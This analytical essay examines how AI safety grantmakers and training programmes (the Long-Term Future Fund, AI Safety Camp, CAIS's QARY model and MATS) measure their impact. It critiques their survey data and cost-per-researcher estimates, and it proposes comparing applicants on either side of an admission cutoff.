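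These reports became harder to keep up as the number of grants grew. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) describes a round of 27 grants worth $1,650,795, and the fund made several hundred grants in the following two years. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports, and the fund moved to a database of grants. In December 2021 it also let grantees opt out of public reporting. *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (2021) explains that several people had not applied because they did not want their grant made public. For example, some feared for their job prospects or would have been asking for help with their mental health.

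Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, cover the last months of 2021, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues the period to April 2023. The next report, by Linchuan Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, runs to March 2024:

| Period | Grants | No public entry | Anonymous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 34 grantees, $2,081,577 | 2 grantees | No figure |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 grants, $12.16M paid | 52 grantees, $1.41M | No figure |
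| May 2023 to March 2024 | About 130 listed | 13 grantees, $529,819 | 25 grantees, $790,251 |

An anonymous entry still gives the amount and usually a purpose, so donors can see what kind of work they are paying for, but an outsider cannot look up the result without a name. In the last period in the table, 38 grants, or about 27 per cent, were anonymous, so a search like Sempere's would have to leave them out. Roughly the same share was missing from Sempere's own search when he finished it.

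The figures on anonymity are uncertain. The report puts anonymous grants at about 10 per cent of the total, but the 25 anonymous grants are nearly a fifth of those it lists. The amounts shown for those 25 add up to just over $1 million, more than the stated total of $790,251, although one of the grants dates from April 2024. The largest grant in the list, $275,000 for a platform for interpretability research, went to an anonymous recipient.

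Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, had become somewhat more doubtful about anonymous grants. He thought people had first sought anonymity to protect sensitive personal matters or, less often, dangerous information, but that some now probably did so because having their funder publicly known was a nuisance. At least one other manager disagreed with him. A donor commenting on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* had suggested the compromise of publishing anonymous totals for each type of grant, such as $100,000 for individuals' mental health. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to stay out of even broad categories.

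Bergal later described the change as a choice between two ways of doing good: informing the wider community and making more good grants. She preferred the second and believed that optional reporting had brought in better applications. She may be right, but outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the grants that would show it.

### The managers' own evidence of impact

The fund did publish some results. Linchuan Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe seven grants at length, but warn that these were unlikely to be typical. One grant paid $1,500 for computing time and led to a published paper and benchmark on whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also do so on hard ones. Another paid two researchers $40,000 to turn their blog posts into academic publications. By the time of the report, that grant had led to two preprints but apparently no formal publication.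 Miles received a further $121,575, although he had gone a year without a new video. The managers remained happy with his work, and he then published a long video.

A more important case is Logan Smith, whom the fund had supported for two years at $40,000 every six months. Smith and his colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models, and Zhang thought this work was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. But Anthropic published very similar research. A senior figure in the field, who saw a draft of the report, objected that the two had appeared at around the same time and that only Anthropic's provided enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but said he lacked the expertise to judge. If the critic was right, the grants made little difference to the science, even if the paper was good. The grants may still have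 helped train researchers, since Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported in this area.

Bergal guessed that, overall, the fund had been "pretty (positively) impactful". It was one of the first to make small grants to individuals, and it accepted applications for almost anything at any time. She named seven grantees that stood out, including Miles and the programme that became MATS, but did not estimate how much good they had done or what would have happened without the money.

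She also worked at Open Philanthropy, and she said her experience at the fund had led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster and look into some areas sooner. A grant-by-grant review would miss this benefit, and her account is the only evidence for it. Open Philanthropy's budget was many times larger than the fund's, so even a small improvement there could matter more than dozens of the fund's own grants.

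A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, said managers had so little time that they relied on their personal networks, which made applicants they already knew much more likely to get money. Looking up the successful applicants, as Sempere did, cannot show how many good applicants from outside those networks the fund turned down.

### A track record that belongs to people

In 2026 the fund's managers decided to step back, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. The manager who announced the closure said the old name was not handed over because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

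If he was right, the earlier evaluations went out of date quickly, even while the fund was open. Bergal lists at least five permanent managers who left between 2020 and 2023, so the team whose grants Sempere checked had largely changed by the time Giving What We Can recommended the fund. A donor who relied on both evaluations would have been combining evidence about one group's results with evidence about another group's process. Future reviews could avoid this by recording which manager backed each grant, but with only a few grants per manager, differences between managers would mostly reflect luck.

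Giving What We Can also declined to apply its verdict on the old fund to the new one. Its *Transformative AI Fund* notes that the new fund has full-time managers and a narrower focus. It considers it encouraging that the old managers handed over roughly $1 million they could have given out as grants themselves. This is modest evidence, because they kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly to give out through Lightcone Commons, and one of them planned to advise the new fund.

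Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which leaves Giving What We Can without either of the catastrophic-risk funds it had recommended since 2023. Giving What We Can writes in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it approached eight possible replacements and found only one available and ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans to assess several others in early 2027, and the Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part.

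Giving What We Can expects the new fund to have a record of grants to examine by then. But the fund launched only in August 2026. A six-month stipend that started in October would run until the end of March, so the evaluators will have many grant decisions to review but few finished projects.

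## AI Safety Camp: the cost of one additional researcher

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams, each with a research lead, to work on one project and write it up. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a January 2024 report by the research consultancy Arb Research, estimates how much the camp spends for each researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. Neither outside evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated a cost per result.

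Arb chose this measure using a simple model from growth economics. In the model, a field's output is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, productivity and how well they are matched to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and a short camp is unlikely to change the other three for long. Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research because it considered this too difficult.

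The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and paid Arb $10,000 for it. A note on the assessment discloses that Arb's directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, had both attended the camp. Their colleague Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and two organisers could comment before publication. The conflict of interest extended to the survey data, because Leech was one of the few respondents who called the camp pivotal to their move into AI safety, and Arb names him as typical of that group. Arb based its main estimate on other evidence, however.

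### From 101 participants to eight

Holton used a survey of everyone who had attended the camp, which received 24 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. His team also searched for what 101 people from camps 4 to 6 had gone on to do. Those camps had ended long enough ago for participants' later work to be visible, and all three were held online in a similar format.

| Among the 101 people tracked | Number | Share |
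|---|---|---|
| Had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts | 67 | 66% |
| Had a publication on AI or AI safety | 48 | 48% |
| First published after the camp, not counting the camp project or its follow-ups | 21 | 20.8% |
| Plausibly changed career because of the camp | 8 | 7.9% |

Nearly half of these participants had published on AI or AI safety. Holton's figure of 21 excludes people who had published before the camp and those whose only publication grew out of it. He then reduced the 21 to eight by removing people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because he thought they might well have published anyway.

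That last filter is crude. It excludes an experienced machine learning researcher who turned to safety because of the camp, and who might be the most valuable convert, but includes a novice who had already decided to enter the field and used the camp as a first step. Arb lists the second problem as a weakness, because the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety and there was no comparison group to show how many of them would have published without it. The search also missed anyone who took a policy or engineering job and published nothing. The true number of additional researchers could therefore be higher or lower than eight.

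In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7 per cent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey, so Holton also calculated the rate on the assumption that the camp had been pivotal for none of those who did not reply, which gives four out of 249, or 1.6 per cent.

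The 1.6 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the tracking. If all eight people from camps 4 to 6 were converts, they alone would make up 3.2 per cent of the 249. For the lower figure to be right, at least half of the eight must already have been on their way into the field.

Holton thought 7.9 per cent was the most reasonable of these estimates, and was 70 per cent confident that the camp's conversion rate was between 5 and 10 per cent. His range should have been wider, because with eight converts out of 101, chance alone gives a 70 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 11 per cent, and some of the eight may not have needed the camp. However, he had expected to find almost no real conversions, and the clear examples surprised him.

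The estimate does not count any benefit from the eight respondents whom the camp only nudged, though they may have started sooner because of it. This probably makes little difference. If each started six months sooner, they would add four years of research in total, compared with 40 years if the four people who joined the field because of the camp each stay for ten years.

### Where the range from $6,000 to $60,000 comes from

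Arb divided the camp's yearly budget by the number of people it converts:

$$\text{cost per researcher} = \frac{\text{budget}}{\text{participants} \times \text{conversion rate}}$$

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. The two middle rows of this table reproduce Arb's four estimates. The top and bottom rows use the same calculation with the most and least favourable conversion rates above.

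| Conversion rate | Cost with a $60,000 budget | Cost with a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% (everyone who first published after the camp) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (survey, no converts among those who did not reply) | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Arb's own estimates differ by a factor of ten. The budget accounts for a factor of five and the conversion rate for a factor of two, even though the budget is the only one of these a donor can look up. The organisers had proposed a cheap version of the camp and a normal one. In their funding case, the normal version was budgeted at $313,000, including $185,000 for participants' stipends and $126,000 for three organisers' salaries. For a donor deciding whether to fund that version, the relevant estimates are $30,000 and $60,000, in the right-hand column.

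Arb's summary instead gives the two middle estimates, "roughly $12–30K per researcher". The $12K estimate combines the cheap camp with the worse conversion rate, and the $30K estimate combines the full camp with the better rate. These pairings would make sense if stipends and extra staff raised the conversion rate, but Arb had no evidence on this.

The cost per additional researcher also depends on the number of participants. The normal budget was meant to cover 40 research leads and 120 team members, not 100 people. If 5 to 10 per cent of the 120 converted, each additional researcher would cost $26,000 to $52,000. But the conversion rate comes from camps that averaged 34 people, and the ninth edition took 130. The average from the smaller camps doesn't show whether a camp that quadruples in size would have to accept people who are less likely to stay in the field or would reach good people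 it used to turn away.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the assessment that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated together. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the data from camps 4 to 6 more. His reply addresses the differences among past camps, but the next camp may differ too. A grantmaker had earlier recommended against funding a new camp because the research leads seemed to him markedly weaker than in previous years, and he was not comfortable relying on what past camps had achieved.

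The camp was short of money at the time, and its fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, quotes the $12,000 to $30,000 as a preliminary finding. A later *Funding Case* says that alumni founded ten organisations and took 43 jobs in AI safety, but neither figure accounts for what would have happened without the camp. In early 2026 the camp's organiser, Remmelt Ellen, asked for $90,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. With 100 participants and Arb's conversion rates, that would come to $9,000 to $18,000 per researcher, but those rates describe camps held six to eight editions earlier.

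### Comparison with a year's training grant

Arb compared the camp with grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's database that paid people to build up their skills in AI safety. These grants cost an average of $53,000 for a year. Holton concluded that the camp compared favourably, even on the generous assumption that every such grant creates a researcher who would not otherwise have succeeded.

The $53,000 figure for training grants is the cost of one year of one person's time. The camp's figure is the cost of one additional researcher, so it includes the money spent on the 90 or more participants in every hundred whom the camp did not turn into researchers. Per participant, the camp costs far less, at $600 to $3,000. To compare the grants with the camp, an evaluator would have to divide $53,000 by the share of grantees who became researchers because of the grant. If that share were one in four,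 the grants would cost $212,000 per additional researcher.

This makes the camp look even better, but the camp's figure leaves out most of the cost of training someone. A former participant wrote that he got his start in alignment through the camp, took an introductory course alongside it, attended two rounds of the MATS fellowship and then lived on a research grant. If the camp was pivotal for him, it can count him as one additional researcher for $12,000 to $30,000, but MATS and his funder may each be able to count him too. Adding one year's training grant to the camp's cost brings the total to between $65,000 and $83,000.

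Ryan Kidd of MATS also objected to Arb's comparison between the cost of creating a new researcher, which Arb put at about $40,000 for this comparison, and the $80,000 it takes to fund an existing one for a year. He called this a false equivalence, because a funder can't pay for good researchers unless someone has first trained them. He also thought the field was short of mentoring more than money. Holton accepted that programmes for different career stages complement each other, so a lower cost per head at one stage is no reason to move all the money there.

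The value of a new researcher to a funder also depends on who pays the salary. If a company or a government pays, the philanthropist gets years of research for the cost of the conversion. If the same philanthropist pays, the newcomer's project takes money from another one. A reader pointed out that the project that loses funding is the weakest one that would have been funded, not the second best, and Holton agreed. The gain is the difference in value between the newcomer's project and the one it displaces, which may be large or small.

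### Research years instead of researchers

A simple count of researchers gives equal weight to a professor who redirects a whole laboratory and a student who publishes once. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and runs training programmes, commissioned a model that weights them differently. The center's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the model to three events at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

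The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at the peak of their productivity, starting now. The work has to be as relevant to AI safety as research on adversarial robustness, which is about making models resist inputs designed to fool them. A participant's total is:

$$\text{QARYs} = s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

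Here *s* is a weight for the person's role and *a* is their ability. Inside the 60-year integral, *h* is the share of their time spent on research, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* their productivity compared with its peak, *d* the discount for later research, and *k* the chance that they are still working in AI. The model calculates the total with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

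In a simple example from the Center, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 scientists and gives each a 1 per cent chance of switching from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Each scientist adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The three real events were a competition to detect trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), a social event, and a workshop with prizes. The table shows their QARYs per $1 million as the Center added one group of assumptions after another:

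| Stage of the model | Competition ($65,000) | Social ($5,200) | Workshop ($110,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of people only | 1,800 | 34,000 | 3,100 |
| Plus role | 690 | 77,000 | 6,500 |
| Plus ability and relevance | 5,500 | 394,000 | 47,000 |
| Plus productivity, leaving the field and discounting | 390 | 29,000 | 3,300 |

In total, the competition comes to 26 QARYs, the social to 150 and the workshop to 360.

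Researchers are weighted by role: one for a scientist, ten for a professor, and a tenth for an engineer or a doctoral student, although students count for more once they graduate. The competition compares less well after this weighting because many of its entrants were engineers. The Center assumed average ability for everyone, so ability does not affect the comparison.

Assumptions about relevance have a large effect but almost no evidence behind them. The Center considers research on trojans ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered the competition already worked on trojans and the other half on something one-hundredth as relevant, for an average relevance of 5.05. It then assumed that the competition moved 2 per cent of their research towards trojans, raising the average to 5.15. This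 increase of 0.1 is ten times the shift in the simple example, and it lasts for the rest of a career.

The Center estimated these shifts by asking people who knew the programmes for their impressions, then adjusting the answers. It says this is not a robust way to estimate something so important, and that most of the model's assumptions came "second-hand following a short moment of thought". This method can produce questionable estimates, as it did for the social. The event cost about $15 a head and drew roughly 350 people, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The estimate of 150 QARYs therefore amounts to more than 0.4 QARYs per attendee.

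### Discounting, and a missing factor of ten

The last row of the table is about 14 times lower than the one above it, for all three events. Most of the fall comes from discounting. The Center values research at 20 per cent less for each year it has to wait, so 60 equal years of work, starting now, are worth five:

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^{59} \approx 5$$

The Center reasoned that new research topics often grow exponentially, so an early contributor affects everyone who comes later. If work on a topic had begun a year sooner, the field might have 20 per cent more researchers today. The Center thought even 30 per cent a year plausible, and an early arrival of advanced AI would raise the rate further. It also acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and will be worth more later.

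The same step lowers the estimates more for programmes aimed at students, because students start their research years later. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which the Center released alongside the other evaluation, reports that the estimate falls by a factor of about 20 for a university student group that included doctoral students, 50 for a summer course and for undergraduate stipends, and 70 for the Atlas Fellowship, which took high-school students. The final results, in QARYs per $1 million, are 340 for the stipends, 140 for the student group, 19 for the summer course and 4.7 for Atlas.

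Both evaluations also compare the programmes with paying a researcher to work on trojans for a while. The benefit of paying a scientist $500,000 for one year is estimated at 84 QARYs. The figure is this high because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and the topic ten times as relevant, which makes 100, and then applies a small discount. But a reader of the published code reported that every ability setting in the parameter files was one, as was the average the model printed, and asked where the factor of ten came from. The discussion contains no answer.

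The documentation does not supply one either. *Parameters*, the guide to those files, explains how the model stores each set of assumptions with and without a programme, but does not mention a tenfold ability. It refers readers to a spreadsheet, the Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, whose opening page lists the contents of the other tabs but gives no values. The published figure of 84 is hard to reach without the full hundredfold, so the factor probably enters the calculation outside the ability settings.

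The comparison depends on whether the factor of ten for the scientist's ability is justified. With a scientist of average ability, direct funding would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170. The summer course, which looks nine times worse than direct funding, would then be slightly better.

### The camp in QARYs

When a reader of Arb's assessment pointed to this model, Holton made a quick conversion. He supposed that each new researcher does ten years' worth of QARYs and costs $30,000:

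$$\frac{10\ \text{QARYs}}{\$30{,}000} \times \$1{,}000{,}000 \approx 333\ \text{QARYs per } \$1\text{ million}$$

The figure of 333 is close to the one for undergraduate stipends. He thought it was similar to the Center's result for its summer course, but that course scored 19.

Another reader, Joel Becker, objected that the Center's model would give a much lower number. It counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20 per cent discount rate even an endless career is worth only five present years, so nobody can contribute ten. Holton redid the sum. Ten years of work, discounted, come to about 4.5. He guessed from the jobs that participants had taken that half of them become scientists, and ignored the engineers:

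$$333 \times 0.45 \times 0.5 \approx 75$$

Counting the engineers at a tenth each would have raised this only to about 82. Holton also noted that the camp takes newcomers, who need time before they do their own research. A three-year delay multiplies the result by 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 0.51, and leaves about 38 QARYs per $1 million, a ninth of his initial estimate.

These estimates assume that an additional researcher costs $30,000. Across Arb's full range, the same calculation gives about 190 QARYs per $1 million at $6,000 per researcher and 19 at $60,000. The camp could therefore rank anywhere from just below the undergraduate stipends, ahead of the student group, to level with the summer course near the bottom of the list. Holton also did not adjust for relevance. If the camp's converts worked on topics that the Center rates ten times as highly as adversarial robustness, such as trojans,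 all these figures would be ten times higher.

### What such models can rank

A QARY model is most useful for comparing versions of the same programme, because the assumptions they share cancel out. The Center estimated that a workshop with $75,000 less in prize money would produce 250 QARYs instead of 360, but about twice as many per dollar. Using a discount rate other than 20 per cent would change both numbers by nearly the same proportion, so someone who rejects that rate could still accept the conclusion.

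The order of the three NeurIPS events also stays the same whatever the discount rate. It depends much more on how much each event changed people's research. The social is rated about 75 times as cost-effective as the competition because it was cheap, drew many professors, and, the Center assumed, changed their research nearly as much as the competition changed its participants'. If the social changed research only a hundredth as much as the Center assumed, its score drops from 29,000 to 290 and it falls behind the competition. A high score for a $5,200 social would also be a poor guide to spending $1 million, since the Center expects socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

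Comparing programmes for students with programmes for professionals is harder because the discount rate no longer cancels out. The Center for AI Safety says in its introduction to the model that it would need six research years eight years from now to make up for losing one today. Someone who thinks research gains 20 per cent in value each year would need only 0.23 research years. These figures differ by a factor of 26, and no evaluation of past programmes can show which view is right. Even among the student programmes, the student group comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

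Disagreements about relevance have an even larger effect. The Center found that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. The model gives no value to politicians or lobbyists, so work other than research counts for nothing. AI Safety Camp's ninth edition included a project on copyright litigation, which the model would treat as a cost with no benefit.

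The Center suggested improving its estimates by looking up what participants had published before and after a programme, and doing the same for similar people who had not taken part. Arb had done this for the camp's 101 participants, but not for a comparison group. Arb charged $10,000, less than the lower of the two figures its summary gave for the cost of one new researcher, so adding a comparison group need not have cost much.

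## MATS and the missing comparison group

AI Safety Camp runs on little money and paid an outside consultancy to assess it. MATS has far more money than the camp and has published more about its former fellows than most AI safety training programmes. But neither programme has published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places each fellow with an experienced researcher for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. The mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from non-profits such as Redwood Research. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and housing, food and travel. The stipends and computing for a cohort of 120 therefore cost up to $5.2 million. Fellows can then apply for another six to twelve months of support,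 and more than 80 per cent of those who apply get it. By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni.

### What former fellows reported

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent.

| What alumni reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Working on alignment, in a job or internship | 49% |
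| Working on alignment independently | 29% |
| Working on making AI more capable | 1.4% |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% |
| Publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | 78% |
| MATS brought publication forward by one to six months | 14% |
| MATS brought publication forward by more than six months | 10% |
| Would have joined MATS for no stipend | 30% |

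The first two rows add up to the headline figure of 78 per cent working on alignment, or about 56 people. Roughly 85 alumni did not reply, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of them worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. MATS could narrow this range without another survey, because most people's jobs are public information. It said at the time that it was looking up where every former fellow worked.

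The figure for publications is harder to interpret. Only 68 per cent of the 72 respondents had published anything, so the 78 per cent who gave MATS some credit cannot be a share of all respondents. If it is a share of those who had published, it is about 38 people. MATS also combined "possibly" with "probably", and a fellow who saw a one in five chance that the paper depended on MATS could honestly have ticked "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their ideas.

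Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited the field's training programmes in 2026, thought the 30 per cent who would have joined unpaid might be the most important finding. People that keen are the most likely to have got into alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the programme's effect. The warning is fair, but willingness to work unpaid is weak evidence for it, because fellows also got housing, meals and a mentor, and someone with no other way into the field could want these badly.

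At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without MATS. Their answers are more useful because they did not yet know how the programme would go. 24 per cent chose alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent chose alignment research with one. Another 21 per cent expected to work at a technology company on something else. So up to 37 per cent would have been doing alignment research anyway, though perhaps less well.

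A few alumni thought MATS had done some harm. One felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards and lost interest for a while. Another, who would count as a success in an employment figure, would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70 per cent sure the change was for the better.

The strongest individual claims are about new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research group, claimed more modestly that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. MATS also lists Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs among its alumni's start-ups, and its total has since passed 30 initiatives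 of all kinds. Founders' accounts are better evidence than tick-box answers because founders know where the team met and who gave early advice. But neither Hobbhahn nor an outsider can observe what he would have done without MATS.

### Newer data and MATS's own warnings

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warned that the survey was opt-in, skewed heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and relied only on their own view of what MATS had caused. It recommended treating the results as an upper bound.

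The analysis covers 106 of the respondents, from cohorts four to eight. About 75 per cent of those from cohorts four to seven had published since MATS, compared with 36 per cent of those from cohort eight, who had less time to publish. Comparing cohorts therefore requires measuring each one at the same interval after it ends.

The employment columns in the same analysis cannot be relied on. For the 18 people whose most recent programme was cohort eight's extension, they list 94 per cent at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a frontier laboratory. Either these categories overlap heavily or they are miscoded. The text beside the table also gives the share at safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more, but the table shows at least 83 per cent for every cohort.

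MATS's public headline figure has also changed. Earlier in 2026, MATS announced that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By August, the figure was 75 per cent of those who graduated before 2026. The newer figure includes people who left more recently, so the drop need not mean that MATS is getting worse. Fellows who finished an extension in 2024 looked less settled still. Five months later, according to MATS, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and 17 per cent had not found employment. A third were doing independent research, and 6 per cent had joined a technical safety organisation. Such figures depend heavily on whether an independent researcher living on a grant counts as "working in AI safety".

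MATS has also published data about its applicants, which an evaluator needs for a comparison group. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants. In the experimental research track, it then scored the others on research skills (50 per cent of the total), technical skills (35 per cent) and soft skills (15 per cent), and about 600 went forward. Mentors reviewed the applicants to their own projects and ranked the ones they wanted. About 120 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

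MATS (2026) compared earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings, perhaps partly because nearly everyone admitted had a good score, so scores varied little. MATS concluded that selecting people from their applications is "fundamentally noisy". This is useful to an evaluator because it suggests that people who were narrowly admitted and people who were narrowly rejected are much alike.

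### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters looked at what 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS and AI Safety Camp, had published about their results. She was new to the field and had no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to find the figures and then checked each one on the programme's own page.

| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
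| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success that it fixed before a cohort started | 0 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million, said that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covered. Talos, a policy fellowship, did give its numbers (58 of 83 alumni), but only in an appeal for donations. Some programmes gave different figures in different places, which Thomas-Walters attributed to ordinary updating rather than dishonesty.

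She also observed that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. Kidd, MATS's co-director, thought this was because better-funded programmes had less reason to commission assessments, whereas AI Safety Camp had commissioned its own because it was struggling to raise money. He is probably right, so donors who want evidence will have to ask for it. The audit could count only what programmes had published, so it missed internal work such as Coefficient Giving's unreleased studies of MATS.

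The audit soon prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. According to its staff, the assessment includes a response rate, an adjustment for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and measures they set before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps ran. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

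Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's main course, wrote in 2024 that organisers will never know which later steps such a course caused, because the people who take it are already interested in the subject. That is true if organisers study only the people who took the course. They could also study the applicants who did not get in, who were interested too and whose names, contact details and usually scores the programmes already have.

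### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity, a method for programmes that score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 80 points. Someone who scores 81 is probably a better researcher than someone who scores 50, but hardly better than someone who scores 79 and just misses a place. If later success rises gradually with the score but jumps at 80, the programme is the most likely cause of the jump.

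For a fellowship that has already run several cohorts, the study would go as follows:

1. Fix the outcome before anyone sees the data. Thomas-Walters suggests whether a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. The researchers should post these definitions and their planned analysis publicly, with a date.
2. Get permission to use the scores. Applicants supplied their information for a selection decision, so the programme needs their fresh consent or a documented legal basis for using it in research. New application forms can include a tick box.
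3. Take the applicants on both sides of the cutoff, replace their names with codes, and publish nothing about individuals.
4. Look up what they are doing now, from professional profiles and publication lists. Whoever decides whether a job counts as AI safety should not know who got a place. Since former fellows usually mention the fellowship on their profiles, someone else has to remove it first.
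5. Estimate the jump at the cutoff.

In the simplest version, the last step fits a straight line on each side:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + \beta (s_i - c) + \gamma D_i (s_i - c) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *Y* is 1 if person *i* works in AI safety after 18 months and 0 if not, *s* is the person's score, *c* is the cutoff, and *D* is 1 for people above it. The slope is *β* below the cutoff and *β + γ* above it, and *ε* is everything the score does not capture. The jump at the cutoff, *τ*, is the estimate of the programme's effect.

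Asking rejected applicants for consent could bring back the problem of non-response, if those who did well are more willing to take part than those who gave up. Using a legal basis that covers all of them, with strict protection of identities, would give a more reliable answer than getting consent from half.

MATS has a hard cutoff, but it comes too early in selection to provide a useful comparison group. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* explains that a single score decided which applicants went forward to the mentors' review. Mentors almost never picked anyone from the lowest-scoring tenths of the 600 who got that far, so scoring just above the cutoff barely raised an applicant's chance of a place. If it raised that chance by two percentage points, and a place raised the chance of working in AI safety by ten points, the share of applicants working in AI safety would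 jump by only 0.2 points at the cutoff, which no realistic study could detect.

The line between offers and the waiting list would work better. Each mentor's ranking has a last person who got an offer and a first who did not. The groups would not separate cleanly, because MATS also takes applicants' preferences into account, some people on the waiting list may get a place later, and others reapply. MATS says it routinely admits people who have applied many times. An evaluator can still compare people by their original result and then correct for the mixing:

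$$\text{effect of a place} = \frac{\text{gap in the outcome}}{\text{gap in the share who became fellows}}$$

If 90 per cent of those with an offer and 20 per cent of those without one eventually became fellows, a gap of 7 percentage points in employment between the two groups would imply that the fellowship had an effect of 10 percentage points. This assumes that an offer affects employment only by leading to a place.

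### What this method found in Dutch science

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used the method on a competition much like a fellowship. The main Dutch research funder gives €250,000 grants to scientists who recently finished a doctorate, and it follows the reviewers' scores strictly. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

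| | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won one | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the original grant. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such gap, which makes it unlikely that the winners were simply better scientists. Part of the gap arose because people who just missed the first grant were less likely to apply for another. If they had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own rate, about 15 per cent would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10 per cent.

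Publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff. The grant advanced people's careers without measurably increasing their scientific output. An AI safety training programme could do the same, by giving its fellows a credential that gets them hired over people who would have done equally good research. In MATS's 2025 survey, 30 alumni said MATS had strengthened their résumés, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference, compared with 32 who mentioned better research or technical skills. An evaluation based only on employment could not separate these career advantages from improvements in skill.

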